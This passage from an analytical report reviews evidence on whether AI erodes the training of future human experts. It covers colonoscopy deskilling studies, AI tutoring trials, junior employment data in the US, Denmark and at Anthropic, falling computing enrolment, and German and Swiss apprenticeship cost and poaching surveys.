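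They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study for the American College of Gastroenterology, points out that inspection time could have a large effect on detection. A doctor with more procedures scheduled may look for less time and find less, without having lost any skill.

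The detection rate on the days with AI is another reason for caution. It was 25.3%, also below the rate the doctors had achieved without AI a few months earlier, although this difference could be chance. The rate would fall if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the doctors were more rushed, but a general loss of skill could also lower it.

Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would be unlikely to change much in so short a time for reasons other than AI. But by the same reasoning, AI is less likely to have eroded those skills within three months. A change in attention is more plausible, because doctors who are used to AI assistance may search less thoroughly on days without it. Patients are worse off either way, but a hospital would need to retrain doctors who had lost the skill, whereas reminders or a minimum inspection time might be enough for doctors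 who had stopped looking as hard.

The decline was also uneven. The detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors. Among the fourteen men it fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. The centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand saw the largest falls, as would be expected if their earlier rates had been unusually high. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per patient hardly changed.

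### What happened after doctors gave the software up

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 Norwegian doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they no longer had it. The outcome was the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the six experienced doctors, this rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before.

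This is better evidence than the Polish study on whether harm lasts, because the doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Both results could be right if doctors look less carefully while they are used to AI and recover once it is gone. But for an organisation whose checker fails without warning, performance just after the failure matters, and the Polish doctors' situation is closer to that moment.

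The Norwegian trial also cannot rule out a sizeable loss. Its confidence interval for the experienced doctors is roughly compatible with a fall from 28% to 23% or a rise to 31%. The less experienced doctors' colonoscopies in the last stage came, on average, about 17 months after those in the first, and the doctors might have improved over that time without AI. A trainee whose performance did not change could therefore still have missed out on learning. The trial could not show whether this happened because it had no group of trainees working without AI over the same period. Three of the seven trainees also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last stage.

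One study does compare doctors who trained with and without AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) examined the first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies by each of six newly trained doctors. The three who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the three who had trained without it found them in 30.3%. The doctors trained with AI also seem to have spent longer looking, perhaps because they had learned from the software's frequent alerts to inspect more carefully, but inspection times were missing for 38% of patients.

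Training with AI may have helped these doctors learn, but the difference is weak evidence of this because the doctors were not randomly assigned to their training and each group had only three. Orzeszko and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates ranged from 14% to 36%, so one unusually good or bad doctor could account for the gap. The 6,000 patients make the measurement of each doctor more precise, but they don't make up for having only six doctors.

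### AI and simulation as teachers

People may build more skill with AI when they use it to learn than when they use it to finish a job. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos, Bhandari and Carvalho (2024) randomly assigned 274 people learning mathematics to receive hints from ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Those who received ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than those who received none. The difference in learning between the ChatGPT and human-tutor groups was not significant.

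*Artificial intelligence in radiology education*, a review, describes an experiment that divided 12 radiology residents into three groups to learn a standard way of classifying breast ultrasound findings. Average scores were 52 for residents who learned with computer-aided diagnosis software, 54 for those taught face to face by an expert, and 38 for those who studied alone. With about four people in each group, the experiment is too small to show that software is as good as an expert, but it does suggest that residents can learn something about reading images from software.

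Not every trial of an AI tutor has found a clear benefit. In *AI-Powered Personal Tutors as a Scalable Solution to the 2-Sigma Problem* (2026), pharmacy students who used an AI tutor scored higher than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. More motivated students may also have been more likely to use the tutor.

The main evidence for replacing junior work with designed exercises is a 2011 medical review by McGaghie and colleagues, which Gan and Gan cite. It favoured simulation with deliberate practice, meaning repeated attempts at a defined task with feedback. This helps in training overseers because an instructor can plant an error, see whether the trainee finds it and explain what they missed. In ordinary work, serious errors may be rare and take years to come to light. But an instructor can only plant errors that somebody has thought of, and an underwriter also has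 to recognise when a factory is unlike any in the exercises.

Simulation also does not replace the income from junior work, since a trainee in a simulator produces nothing the firm can sell. To offset that lost income, simulation would have to make training cheaper, for example by saving experts' time.

Some employers are trying to preserve practice on the job instead. Singh and colleagues list measures such as making people handle a minimum number of cases before they get access to AI, or commit to a judgment before they see its answer. The oil company Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before using AI. These rules fit the evidence that people who ask AI for explanations learn more than people who ask it for answers, but most of that evidence comes from people who chose how to use AI. Employees who must record a judgment first can also just put down the first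 thing that comes to mind.

### Which studies tested checking

Solving a problem and finding the mistake in someone else's solution are related skills, but a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other. The tasks in these studies vary in how closely they resemble an overseer's.

| Study | What people did without AI | Did this test checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Debugged and read code, answered questions about concepts | Yes, for errors in code |
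| Bastani and colleagues | Solved mathematics problems | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Solved fraction problems and answered reading questions | No |
| Budzyń and colleagues, Pedersen and colleagues, Orzeszko and colleagues | Looked for growths in the bowel | Partly: they measured finding disease, but not correcting AI |
| Pardos and colleagues | Solved mathematics problems | No |

Trattner describes two experiments on judging whether claims are true, a task closer to reviewing a report. DeVerna and colleagues found that imperfect fact-checking advice from AI could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they had it. Rani and colleagues had people discuss claims with an AI over four weeks. Participants' judgments improved during the discussions but were no better at the start of later sessions, before the AI had helped. Their accuracy on new claims straight after using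 the AI declined from week to week. The study had no comparison group without AI, so boredom or harder claims might explain the decline.

None of these studies tested junior lawyers or underwriters. In ultrasound, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* warns that trainees who learn to measure only with AI may never learn to recognise when the AI is wrong. It acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of lost skill among sonographers.

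A better trial would give some juniors AI for several months, have others do the same work by hand, and later ask both groups to find planted errors in unfamiliar AI work. Trattner proposes a similar design for fact-checking, with a delayed test on new claims and another group that gets no extra practice. An employer could run such a trial with its own trainees, although the group working by hand would be slower.

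Records of how people use AI cannot replace such a trial. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that these records cover enormous numbers of people but mostly show them using skills they already have. A senior engineer who approves good code and a beginner who approves it without understanding it can leave the same record.

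## Employment and enrolment records on how many people are being trained

Juniors can learn on the job only if someone hires them. In the United States, employment among people in their early twenties has fallen since late 2022 in the occupations most exposed to AI, but has grown in other occupations. Researchers disagree about how much of this change is due to AI.

### American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. It tracks the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month.

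Brynjolfsson and colleagues take their main measure of exposure from Eloundou and colleagues, who had GPT-4 rate the tasks in O\*NET, the database that Gan also used. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes, and counts half if this would require extra software built around the model. Brynjolfsson's team then sorts occupations into five groups by exposure. The ratings describe what AI could do, which may be far more than people use it for. Anthropic reports that, by these ratings, language models could play a role in 94% of tasks in computing and mathematical occupations and 90% in office work. A second measure uses records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do, and separates requests to do a task for someone from requests to help them do it.

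The paper reports six facts about the period since November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Fact | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| There is no sign of economy-wide job losses from AI | Employment rose about 6% overall and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations |
| Young people have fallen behind in exposed occupations | Employment at ages 22 to 25 is 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with less exposed occupations; experienced workers show no comparable gap |
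| The gap has grown | It was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026 |
| Firms are hiring fewer young people, not losing more of them | The rate at which young workers leave fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed |
| The decline is in jobs where AI mostly replaces tasks | Where people mostly use AI as a helper, employment is flat or rising |
| Base pay has changed little | Young recruits' starting pay has no clear relationship with exposure |

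The 19% figure compares employment among people aged 22 to 25 in more and less exposed occupations. It fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three, so the ratio between them fell by 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). About half the gap therefore comes from growth in less exposed jobs. The two most exposed groups employed 57% of this age group in late 2022. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in those two groups grew by about 10%.

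Starting pay has not fallen in exposed jobs relative to others, which suggests that not many trainees are accepting lower wages to cover training that their routine work used to pay for. The rigid pay scales that Singh and colleagues describe could explain this, but so could firms no longer wanting trainees at any realistic wage. Base pay also leaves out bonuses and shares, which are large in some exposed occupations, so it may miss part of any fall in pay.

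### Whether AI caused the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their facts descriptive because occupations exposed to AI differ from others in many other ways. They employ more graduates, pay more and are easier to do from home. Any shock to that kind of work since 2022 could produce a similar gap.

Higher interest rates discourage hiring, and the Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Lodefalk (2026) describes a widely shared chart in which American share prices rise by more than 70% after November 2022 while job openings fall by more than 30%, with AI as the suspected cause. The timing of that fall doesn't show how much of it was due to AI and how much to interest rates. But occupations sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI. Adjusting for this sensitivity leaves the gap between the most and least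 exposed occupations at about 18 percentage points. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations responded to interest rates before 2020, mostly in industries that produce goods. Even so, the gap has kept widening since rates peaked, which is harder to explain by interest rates alone.

A related explanation is that companies hired too many people when interest rates were low and then cut back. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, considers this a major reason for the loss of junior technology jobs, according to Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025). Part of the payroll pattern looks like such a correction. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points, leaving it about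 17 points below its 2018–2019 level. A simple correction would have ended by November 2022, when relative employment had already returned to that level. The gap also remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computing occupations, so overhiring in technology cannot be the whole explanation.

Outsourcing and remote work are harder to rule out as explanations. A company that has learned to manage people at home may find it easier to hire abroad, and young employees may learn less from colleagues they rarely meet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, however, find a similar gap among jobs that people cannot do remotely, such as bank teller and receptionist. Lambert and Schindler, using online career profiles and job advertisements, found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link with AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied a similar method to the payroll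 records, the link remained. The two teams measure seniority differently and use different data, and nobody has yet established which difference explains the conflicting results.

The result weakens most when the comparison takes education into account. Among occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. In the sample of firms that begins in 2021, it shrinks from 19 points to 6, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. If AI is best at what people learn from textbooks, its effects should appear in graduate jobs, and the adjustment removes some of the effect it is meant to isolate. If the pandemic damaged students' education, or demand for graduates fell for some other reason, the adjusted gap is closer to the truth.

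In occupations where more than 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment has fallen, with little difference between jobs more and less exposed to AI. Most programmers and financial analysts come through such occupations, so fewer of them are starting out. The cause of this decline matters less for the supply of overseers than for measuring AI's effect on employment.

It is also uncertain how well the payroll sample represents the country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in young people's employment growth between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the ADP records. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only about 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources nearly agree on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points. They disagree about education, health and public administration, where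 the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the exposed jobs. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey for migration may explain part of the disagreement. The evidence of a fall is therefore stronger for software and insurance than for medicine.

The 2025 versions of the paper led with an estimate that compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now lead with the simple comparison. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), their summary of the revision, explains that the within-firm estimates still point the same way but have become more sensitive to technical choices since they improved their data.

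### Firms that adopt AI

Comparing firms shows employers' decisions more directly. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) uses LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements covering about 65 million American workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as an adopter if the firm has advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

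Junior employment at these firms followed the same trend as at other firms from 2015 to 2022. It then began to fall, and after six quarters it was down about 9% relative to the other firms, according to the May 2026 version of the paper. Senior employment showed no break in its trend. As in the payroll records, the decline came mainly from slower hiring. Juniors at adopting firms also became less likely to leave and slightly more likely to be promoted.

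Firms that adopted AI are larger than others and may have reacted differently to the events of 2022. Hosseini and Lichtinger therefore compared firms within the same industry, and juniors with seniors within the same firm, and still found a fall of about 9%. They also found no evidence that changes in monetary policy affect juniors at adopting firms unusually strongly. These checks make interest rates a less likely explanation, but they cannot rule out that firms which wanted fewer juniors for other reasons also adopted AI sooner.

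The decline began in early 2023, when AI could do much less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, and that some of those jobs could return if firms had overestimated AI. Their return has become less likely as AI has taken over tasks such as writing most new code at Google.

The 9% is also a difference between adopters and other firms, so it doesn't measure how many junior jobs were lost overall. Adopters account for about 16% of employment in the sample. If they employ the same share of its juniors, a fall of about 8% in their junior employment and a rise of about 1.5% at other firms would produce roughly that difference and leave the total unchanged. If junior employment instead fell by the full 9% at adopters and none of those juniors found work at other firms, the sample would have lost only about 1.4% of its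 junior jobs. Trainees may still learn less if, as in Ide's model, the firms that no longer hire them were the best places to learn.

Results from other data vary. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite a Swedish study by Lodefalk and colleagues that compared occupations within the same employers. Employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by about 5.5% in highly exposed occupations relative to others, and rose slightly among people over 50. They also cite two analyses that found no systematic difference between more and less exposed occupations. Both used the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly household survey, which has few respondents of any one age in any one occupation and so could easily miss a decline limited to people in their early twenties.

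The strongest evidence of little effect comes from Denmark. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked large surveys on the use of AI chatbots to administrative records of earnings and hours. They compared how earnings and hours changed for workers and workplaces that adopted chatbots and those that did not. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they could rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings or hours. An earlier version of the study also reported no effect in early-career jobs.

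A workplace that had sharply cut its hiring should have recorded fewer hours, so this is evidence against a large early effect in Denmark. The conflict with the American evidence may be smaller than it seems. The Danish results cover about the same period as the American Community Survey comparison, in which the gap was only about 2 points. Most studies that report large declines also follow young people or juniors separately. Finally, the Danish figures end before the past two years of AI progress, when the gap in the American payroll records kept growing.

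### Anthropic's own staff

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that uses AI agents for much of its work. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Juniors fell from 27% to 9% of technical recruits, and from 21% to 14% of technical staff since early 2025, according to figures from the report quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026).

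But Anthropic tripled in size in a year. If its workforce tripled while these shares changed, it now has about 80% more junior technical staff, even though technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of employees. Technical hiring has also grown, and fewer juniors are joining than before only if that hiring has less than tripled. With a smaller junior share, each junior could get less training if seniors spend their time on agents, or more because there are more seniors per junior to learn from.

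Anthropic appears to need more people who can check work. Wilmers and colleagues report that human attention has become the bottleneck, and that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce. Hiring managers now give judgment and autonomy more weight relative to technical expertise. Anthropic is growing fast enough to recruit people who already have that judgment, but Lovett warns that professions will shrink if every firm recruits this way. According to Token Runner, the report acknowledges that none of the company's measures for its staff directly addresses the slowdown in junior hiring.

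Researchers quoted in the Guardian questioned the motives behind Anthropic's report on AI and hiring, and its framing, ahead of a possible stock market listing (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt*, 2026). Anthropic sells AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that they replace a lot of work. It is also an extreme case. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and one of the report's four authors, wrote in July 2026 that AI had not yet had a significant impact on the American labour market (Fortune, 2026).

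### Fewer computing students

Students, as well as employers, decide whether to invest in training. A student who takes a computing degree pays for general training through fees and several years of lost earnings, as Becker expected trainees to do. In autumn 2026, undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at American four-year institutions and 12.3% at two-year institutions, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Graduate enrolment in the subject fell by 10.4%.

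Total undergraduate enrolment rose by 0.6%, so undergraduates are turning away from computing in particular. Enrolment in health subjects rose by 6.2% at four-year institutions, although few of these students will become radiologists. These figures are preliminary. They count everyone enrolled, so they do not show how many students started a computing degree this year.

The fall in graduate computing enrolment has more possible causes. Master's enrolment across all subjects fell by 3.7%, and The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability, limits on federal graduate loans and uncertainty about AI. Quinn's *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (2026) reports that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health had already fallen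 by about 10% between 2024 and 2025.

If students are avoiding computing because they expect fewer jobs, paying employers to train juniors would not be enough on its own, because employers would also need applicants. Someone who starts a four-year degree in 2026 will look for work in 2030, and today's hiring is a poor guide to that market, though the students may be right that the field will need fewer people. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, people who enter after a hiring freeze benefit from the shortage it creates. If students all avoided a field during a freeze, they would make that shortage worse.

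### Why headcount does not measure training

An insurer that cuts its trainees from ten to eight but gives each of them twice as much time with a senior underwriter may be training more than before, though its payroll records would show a decline. Another that keeps all ten but has them approve a model's scores may be training hardly anyone, and its payroll records would show no change.

Some evidence suggests that the content of junior jobs is changing. Hosseini and Lichtinger matched job advertisements to standard task descriptions and found that, after 2023, tasks AI can do became less common in adopting firms' advertisements for juniors. Tasks that had belonged mainly to seniors did not measurably move into those advertisements, though they should have if AI were freeing juniors to start on harder work. Advertisements are an imperfect record of what people do once hired, but the result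 is worrying because it suggests that juniors are losing routine practice without gaining more advanced practice.

Informal teaching may also be declining. Some of Anthropic's engineers report fewer opportunities for mentoring because Claude now answers questions that people used to ask colleagues. One said that junior staff come to them with questions less often. When a junior asks Claude instead, the senior engineer doesn't find out what the junior has misunderstood, even if Claude's answer is better.

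Danish workers surveyed by Humlum and Vestergaard reported widespread new tasks related to AI, including overseeing it. These tasks could teach people to check AI work, but total hours and earnings would not show whether they do. In RFBerlin's *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum warns that anyone who looks only at headline employment and wage numbers will miss the changes under way.

The categories are also broad. The most exposed occupations include software development, but also customer service and clerical work, where most people were never going to become overseers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the remote-capable jobs with relatively low exposure, although contract review is a standard example of junior work that AI can do. A 19% gap across exposed occupations could therefore overstate or understate the change in any one profession. Job titles can also be misleading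 because, according to Dataconomy, companies often advertise junior roles and then fill them with more experienced people.

### When a shortage would appear

The delay in Gan's model could last ten years. Suppose that people in a profession work for 40 years, count as senior after the first ten, and enter in equal numbers each year, so that there are 30 yearly groups of seniors. If entry falls by 20%, the number of seniors stays the same for ten years and then falls each year by two-thirds of 1% of its original level.

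| Years since entry fell by 20% | Fall in seniors if the cut is permanent | Fall in seniors if entry recovers after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 15 | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 6.7% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 13.3% | 3.3% |
| 40 | 20% | 3.3% |

If entry fell in 2023, the number of seniors would first be affected in 2033. A five-year freeze would do little lasting damage in this example, which is one reason to be cautious about predictions of collapse. A permanent cut would do much more damage, but employers would see little sign of it for the first 15 years. The effect would come sooner in a profession where many seniors are about to retire, or where a large share of members started recently, as may be true of software.

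Pay data in the payroll records show no clear sign of a shortage yet. In exposed occupations, real starting pay for older recruits rose slightly faster than in others, while pay for people who stayed with the same employer rose more slowly. Mixed results are to be expected this early, whether or not a shortage is coming.

The payroll records could give a much earlier warning. Most people who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared are now in their late twenties, and the gap between the most and least exposed occupations at ages 26 to 30 is still only 5 to 7 percentage points. Those who have struggled to find a first job since then are mostly younger. If they enter the most exposed occupations a few years late, perhaps after working elsewhere, the gap at 26 to 30 should stay small as they reach that age. If it grows towards the gap now seen among people in their early twenties, many of those late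 entrants have probably missed their chance.

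## Employer surveys on training costs and the loss of trained staff

Researchers in Germany have surveyed employers since the 1970s about what it costs to train juniors and what the firm loses when they leave, which payroll records do not show. Switzerland has now run five such surveys. The surveys cover apprentices, who typically spend about three years learning an occupation, such as electrician or office clerk, at a firm while attending vocational school one or two days a week. Apprentices differ from junior lawyers, but both do useful work while they learn skills that other employers would pay for.

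### What an apprentice costs in Germany

In the 2022/23 training year, an apprentice cost a German firm €26,210 on average and brought in €18,124, nearly all of it through work. The net cost was therefore €8,086, according to a survey of 3,207 firms with apprentices by BIBB (2026), the federal institute for vocational training. The apprentice's pay and benefits made up 60% of the €26,210, and trainers' time 25%. BIBB values the apprentice's work by estimating what the firm would have paid other employees to do it. It gives an hour of skilled work a lower value if the apprentice is slower than a qualified colleague.

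The firm's loss shrinks quickly as the apprentice learns. These are BIBB's averages for three-year apprenticeships.

| Year of training | Cost to the firm | Value of apprentice's work and grants | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | €27,250 | €15,433 | €11,818 |
| Second | €26,339 | €18,764 | €7,575 |
| Third | €27,623 | €24,089 | €3,534 |

Over the three years, the firm invests about €23,000. Only about 26% of apprentices across all occupations brought in more than they cost in the survey year, so most firms need some benefit after the training ends. One benefit is that a firm with its own graduates does not have to hire. Recruiting a skilled worker cost €13,689 on average, mostly because new staff need instruction and work more slowly at first, although half of firms spent less than €5,700.

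But on average, firms still employed only 62% of their former apprentices one year after training, 45% after three years and 36% after five. At the one-year rate, a firm has to train about 1.6 apprentices for each one who stays, which costs about €37,000. After subtracting the average cost of hiring someone instead, the firm has to recover more than €23,000, for example by paying its trained staff less than they produce. This is a rough calculation from separate averages, but it suggests many firms expect the wage compression that Acemoglu and Pischke describe. Apprentices share the cost too, because they usually earn less than half a skilled worker's wage.

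AI could raise a firm's net cost of training by taking over apprentices' simple tasks, which brought in €7,045 a year per apprentice. If apprentices did nothing useful instead, the yearly net cost would nearly double, to about €15,100. However, apprentices spent 38 days a year on simple tasks, worth about €185 a day, and 65 on skilled ones, worth about €164 a day. If they could spend those 38 days on skilled work at the same daily value, the firm would lose only about €800. Skilled work had already risen from 50 days a year in 2017/18. But beginners may be too slow at skilled work to make up for the lost simple tasks, and AI may also take over some of the skilled work.

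These costs are managers' estimates, and they come only from firms that train. Firms that would find training more expensive are less likely to offer it, so the average probably understates the cost for firms that don't train. The share of German firms with apprentices fell from 24.1% in 2007 to 18.9% in 2022, mainly because firms with fewer than ten employees stopped taking them. Net costs for firms of this size rose by 77% after inflation, and they keep only about half their apprentices for a year, compared with 82% at firms with at least 500 employees. Poaching could be part of the reason fewer small firms train, but many also struggle to find apprentices.

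### Why Swiss firms come out ahead

Swiss firms, on average, make money on apprentices before the training ends. The latest survey, for 2022/23, covered about 6,700 firms with apprentices and 3,650 without (Gehret, Kuhn and Schweri, 2025, *Lohnt sich die Ausbildung von Lernenden?*). Firms gain about 3,000 francs less when an apprentice also studies for a vocational baccalaureate, but these apprentices still bring in more than they cost on average, according to *Kosten, Nutzen und Ausbildungsqualität aus Sicht der Betriebe 2025* (SBFI, 2025), a presentation by the Swiss education ministry. In an earlier Swiss survey, about two-thirds of training programmes were profitable (Muehlemann, 2008, *Firm-sponsored Training and Poaching Externalities in Regional Labor Markets*).

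The gap is surprising because the two countries have similar systems. In a 2009 comparison based on earlier surveys, Dionisius and colleagues attributed much of it to Swiss firms giving apprentices more productive work and paying them less relative to skilled staff. German apprentices spent more of their time at the firm on exercises that produced nothing to sell. This still affects costs in Germany, where firms with a separate training workshop have a net cost of €13,692 a year per apprentice, twice that of firms without one.

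Pay and productive work also seem to explain differences elsewhere. A Gatsby Foundation study (2025) matched similar employers in England, Germany and Austria. Over three and a half years, an apprentice heating and ventilation engineer cost the English firm £35,507 more than they brought in and the German firm £14,232 more, while the Austrian firm gained £9,305, according to a table in FE News. The English firm paid much more for its apprentice, and the apprentice's work did not make up the difference. The study covered only one firm per occupation in each country, so it can illustrate how pay and productive work affect the cost of training but cannot measure national averages.

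A firm that profits during the training does not need the apprentice to stay, so poaching cannot make the training unprofitable. But this profit depends on the work that juniors do. A law firm that bills clients for its associates' contract review resembles the typical Swiss firm in this respect. If AI takes over the review, the law firm will have to train as the typical German firm does, accepting a loss now to have skilled staff later.

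### How often rivals poach

German apprenticeships should make poaching easy. Outside examiners grade the apprentices, so rival firms can judge their skills, and the law bars a firm from recovering training costs from an apprentice who leaves. *Poaching and Firm Sponsored Training* (Mohrenweiser, Backes-Gellner and Zwick, 2011) measures how often poaching happens under these conditions.

They counted a firm as a victim of poaching only if its best apprentice in an occupation left for the same occupation elsewhere and earned more there than the best of those who stayed. Counting all departures would have overstated poaching, because a firm may be glad to see a weak apprentice go. By this test, rivals had poached from about 2.9% of training firms. Stockinger and Zwick (2017), in *Apprentice Poaching in Regional Labor Markets*, applied a similar test to 134,602 people who had completed apprenticeships.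 Within ten days, 10,127 of them had started work for another employer, but only 855, or 0.6% of the total, counted as poached.

Firms that lost trained staff to poaching were often in a temporary downturn and may have been unable to match the rival's offer. Mohrenweiser and colleagues reported in a 2013 version of their study that these firms took on slightly fewer apprentices afterwards. In the published 2019 version, they conclude that such firms hardly change their training and that poaching is not a general threat to apprenticeships.

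This conclusion is too strong if it also covers the poaching externality. An employer can gain from training it did not pay for even if it hires an average apprentice, rather than the best one, who leaves the training firm two years later, as long as it pays them less than they produce. The strict test misses such cases, and it also excludes firms with only one apprentice in an occupation and firms that keep none of their graduates. BIBB's figures include later departures, with 38% of apprentices gone after one year, but some of those people went to university or were not wanted by the firm. The share of departures that matters for the theory is between 0.6% and BIBB's much higher figures. Where it falls in that range could change the answer in the earlier worked example, in which a firm that gets no surplus from junior work will train someone with a 20% chance of leaving but not someone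 with a 40% chance.

Firms that fear poaching may also train nobody and so have no trained staff to lose, which comparing regions can detect. Muehlemann and Wolter (2011), in *Firm-sponsored training and poaching externalities in regional labor markets*, found that Swiss firms train less when they have many competitors within a short travel time. According to Stockinger and Zwick, the estimate implies that 10% more competitors are associated with about 2% fewer apprentices. As the theory predicts, the effect appears only among firms that lose money during the training, since the others have no losses to recover. In an earlier version, Muehlemann found that competition affects whether a firm trains at all more than how many apprentices it takes.

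Stockinger and Zwick also found less training in competitive parts of Germany, but the effect was much smaller. Firms with 10% more competitors had about 0.2% to 0.5% fewer apprentices. One reason is that they sampled only firms that already trained, so they could not capture decisions to train nobody. They confirmed that poaching is more common where firms have more competitors. However, 10% more competitors would raise a firm's chance of being poached from only from about 2.6% to 2.7%, which seems too little to explain the fall in training.

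The regional studies suggest that firms in competitive regions train less because they keep fewer of their apprentices, have to pay them more, and can hire good people from other firms relatively cheaply. Stockinger and Zwick interpret the higher pay as a way to persuade the best apprentices to stay, so it may itself be a response to rivals. Low retention and cheap hiring are close to what economists mean by the poaching externality, even if no firm set out to poach staff. But a firm may also hire instead of training because its region already has plenty of skilled people, in which case society may lose nothing. The studies are therefore some evidence that competition for staff reduces training, but they don't show how much of the reduction is underinvestment.

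American hospitals provide an example closer to the work of overseers. A 2013 study by Benson, cited by Stockinger and Zwick, found that hospitals subsidise local nursing schools even though any hospital can hire the graduates. A hospital's incentive to do so grows with its share of the local market for nurses, as Becker's theory predicts for employers with few rivals.

### Why temporary-help agencies train people for free

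In 2001 the MIT economist David Autor tested an explanation for why American temporary-help agencies give free computer training to workers who can leave at any time. He argued that the training helps agencies identify capable workers, because people who expect to do well are more likely to take it and the agency then sees how they perform. Client companies will pay for that information.

In Autor's data, agencies that provided training attracted more able workers but paid them less afterwards. This fits Becker's competitive market less well than Acemoglu and Pischke's model, in which employers know more than their rivals about a worker's ability. Mohrenweiser and colleagues point out that agencies may even be happy to see trained workers leave. A departure therefore does not always mean that the training was a bad investment.

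A software company could do something similar by hiring many juniors, testing them on code with planted errors and keeping those who find the most. But the company would then have a reason to pay only for enough training to tell good reviewers from bad ones. A short computer course is cheap, whereas a reviewer may need years of practice. Autor's result shows that firms sometimes profit from free general training, but it does not imply that they would pay for years of it.

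### Whether managers would choose AI over a junior

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine needing more capacity for entry-level work. Managers at a random half of the firms read about standardised tasks, such as maintaining data or doing simple research. The rest read about tasks that require professional judgment, such as interpreting information or preparing individual recommendations. The managers then rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring another junior, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

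The average was 3.2 for the standardised tasks and about 2.7 for the complex ones. Managers also rated human review of AI's output highly, at 4.3 out of 5 for standardised tasks and slightly more for complex ones. Because each firm received one of the descriptions at random, the difference in the tasks very likely caused the difference in the answers.

This is mildly encouraging for juniors who can already do work that needs judgment, but worse for those who would have learned judgment by starting on simple tasks. Firms could respond by hiring juniors straight into harder work, but Hosseini and Lichtinger found no measurable shift of senior tasks into junior jobs in the American job advertisements they studied.

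Before reading about the tasks, managers also said how they expected AI to affect their hiring over the next two years. The percentages below exclude firms with no need for that kind of employee.

| Expected effect of AI on hiring | Entry-level employees | Experienced employees |
|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 31.3% | 24.9% |
| No effect | 63% | 65% |
| Increase | 5.5% | 10.1% |

Rost and Stephany had predicted that firms would want more experienced people to supervise AI, but more managers expected to reduce hiring of such people than to increase it. Managers who consider human review very important may plan to assign it to existing staff, and may expect AI to save those staff more time than the review takes. The survey gives little sign that these firms expect a shortage of overseers in the next two years, but it covers too short a period to show whether they have planned for the experts they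 will need in ten years.

These answers show which way managers are leaning, but not how many jobs will disappear. A large firm that hires 500 more juniors counts the same as a small one that hires one fewer. Managers also answered without knowing what the AI would cost or who had applied for the job. Only about one in eight of the firms that Rost and Stephany contacted entered the sample, and firms interested in AI may have been more likely to reply.

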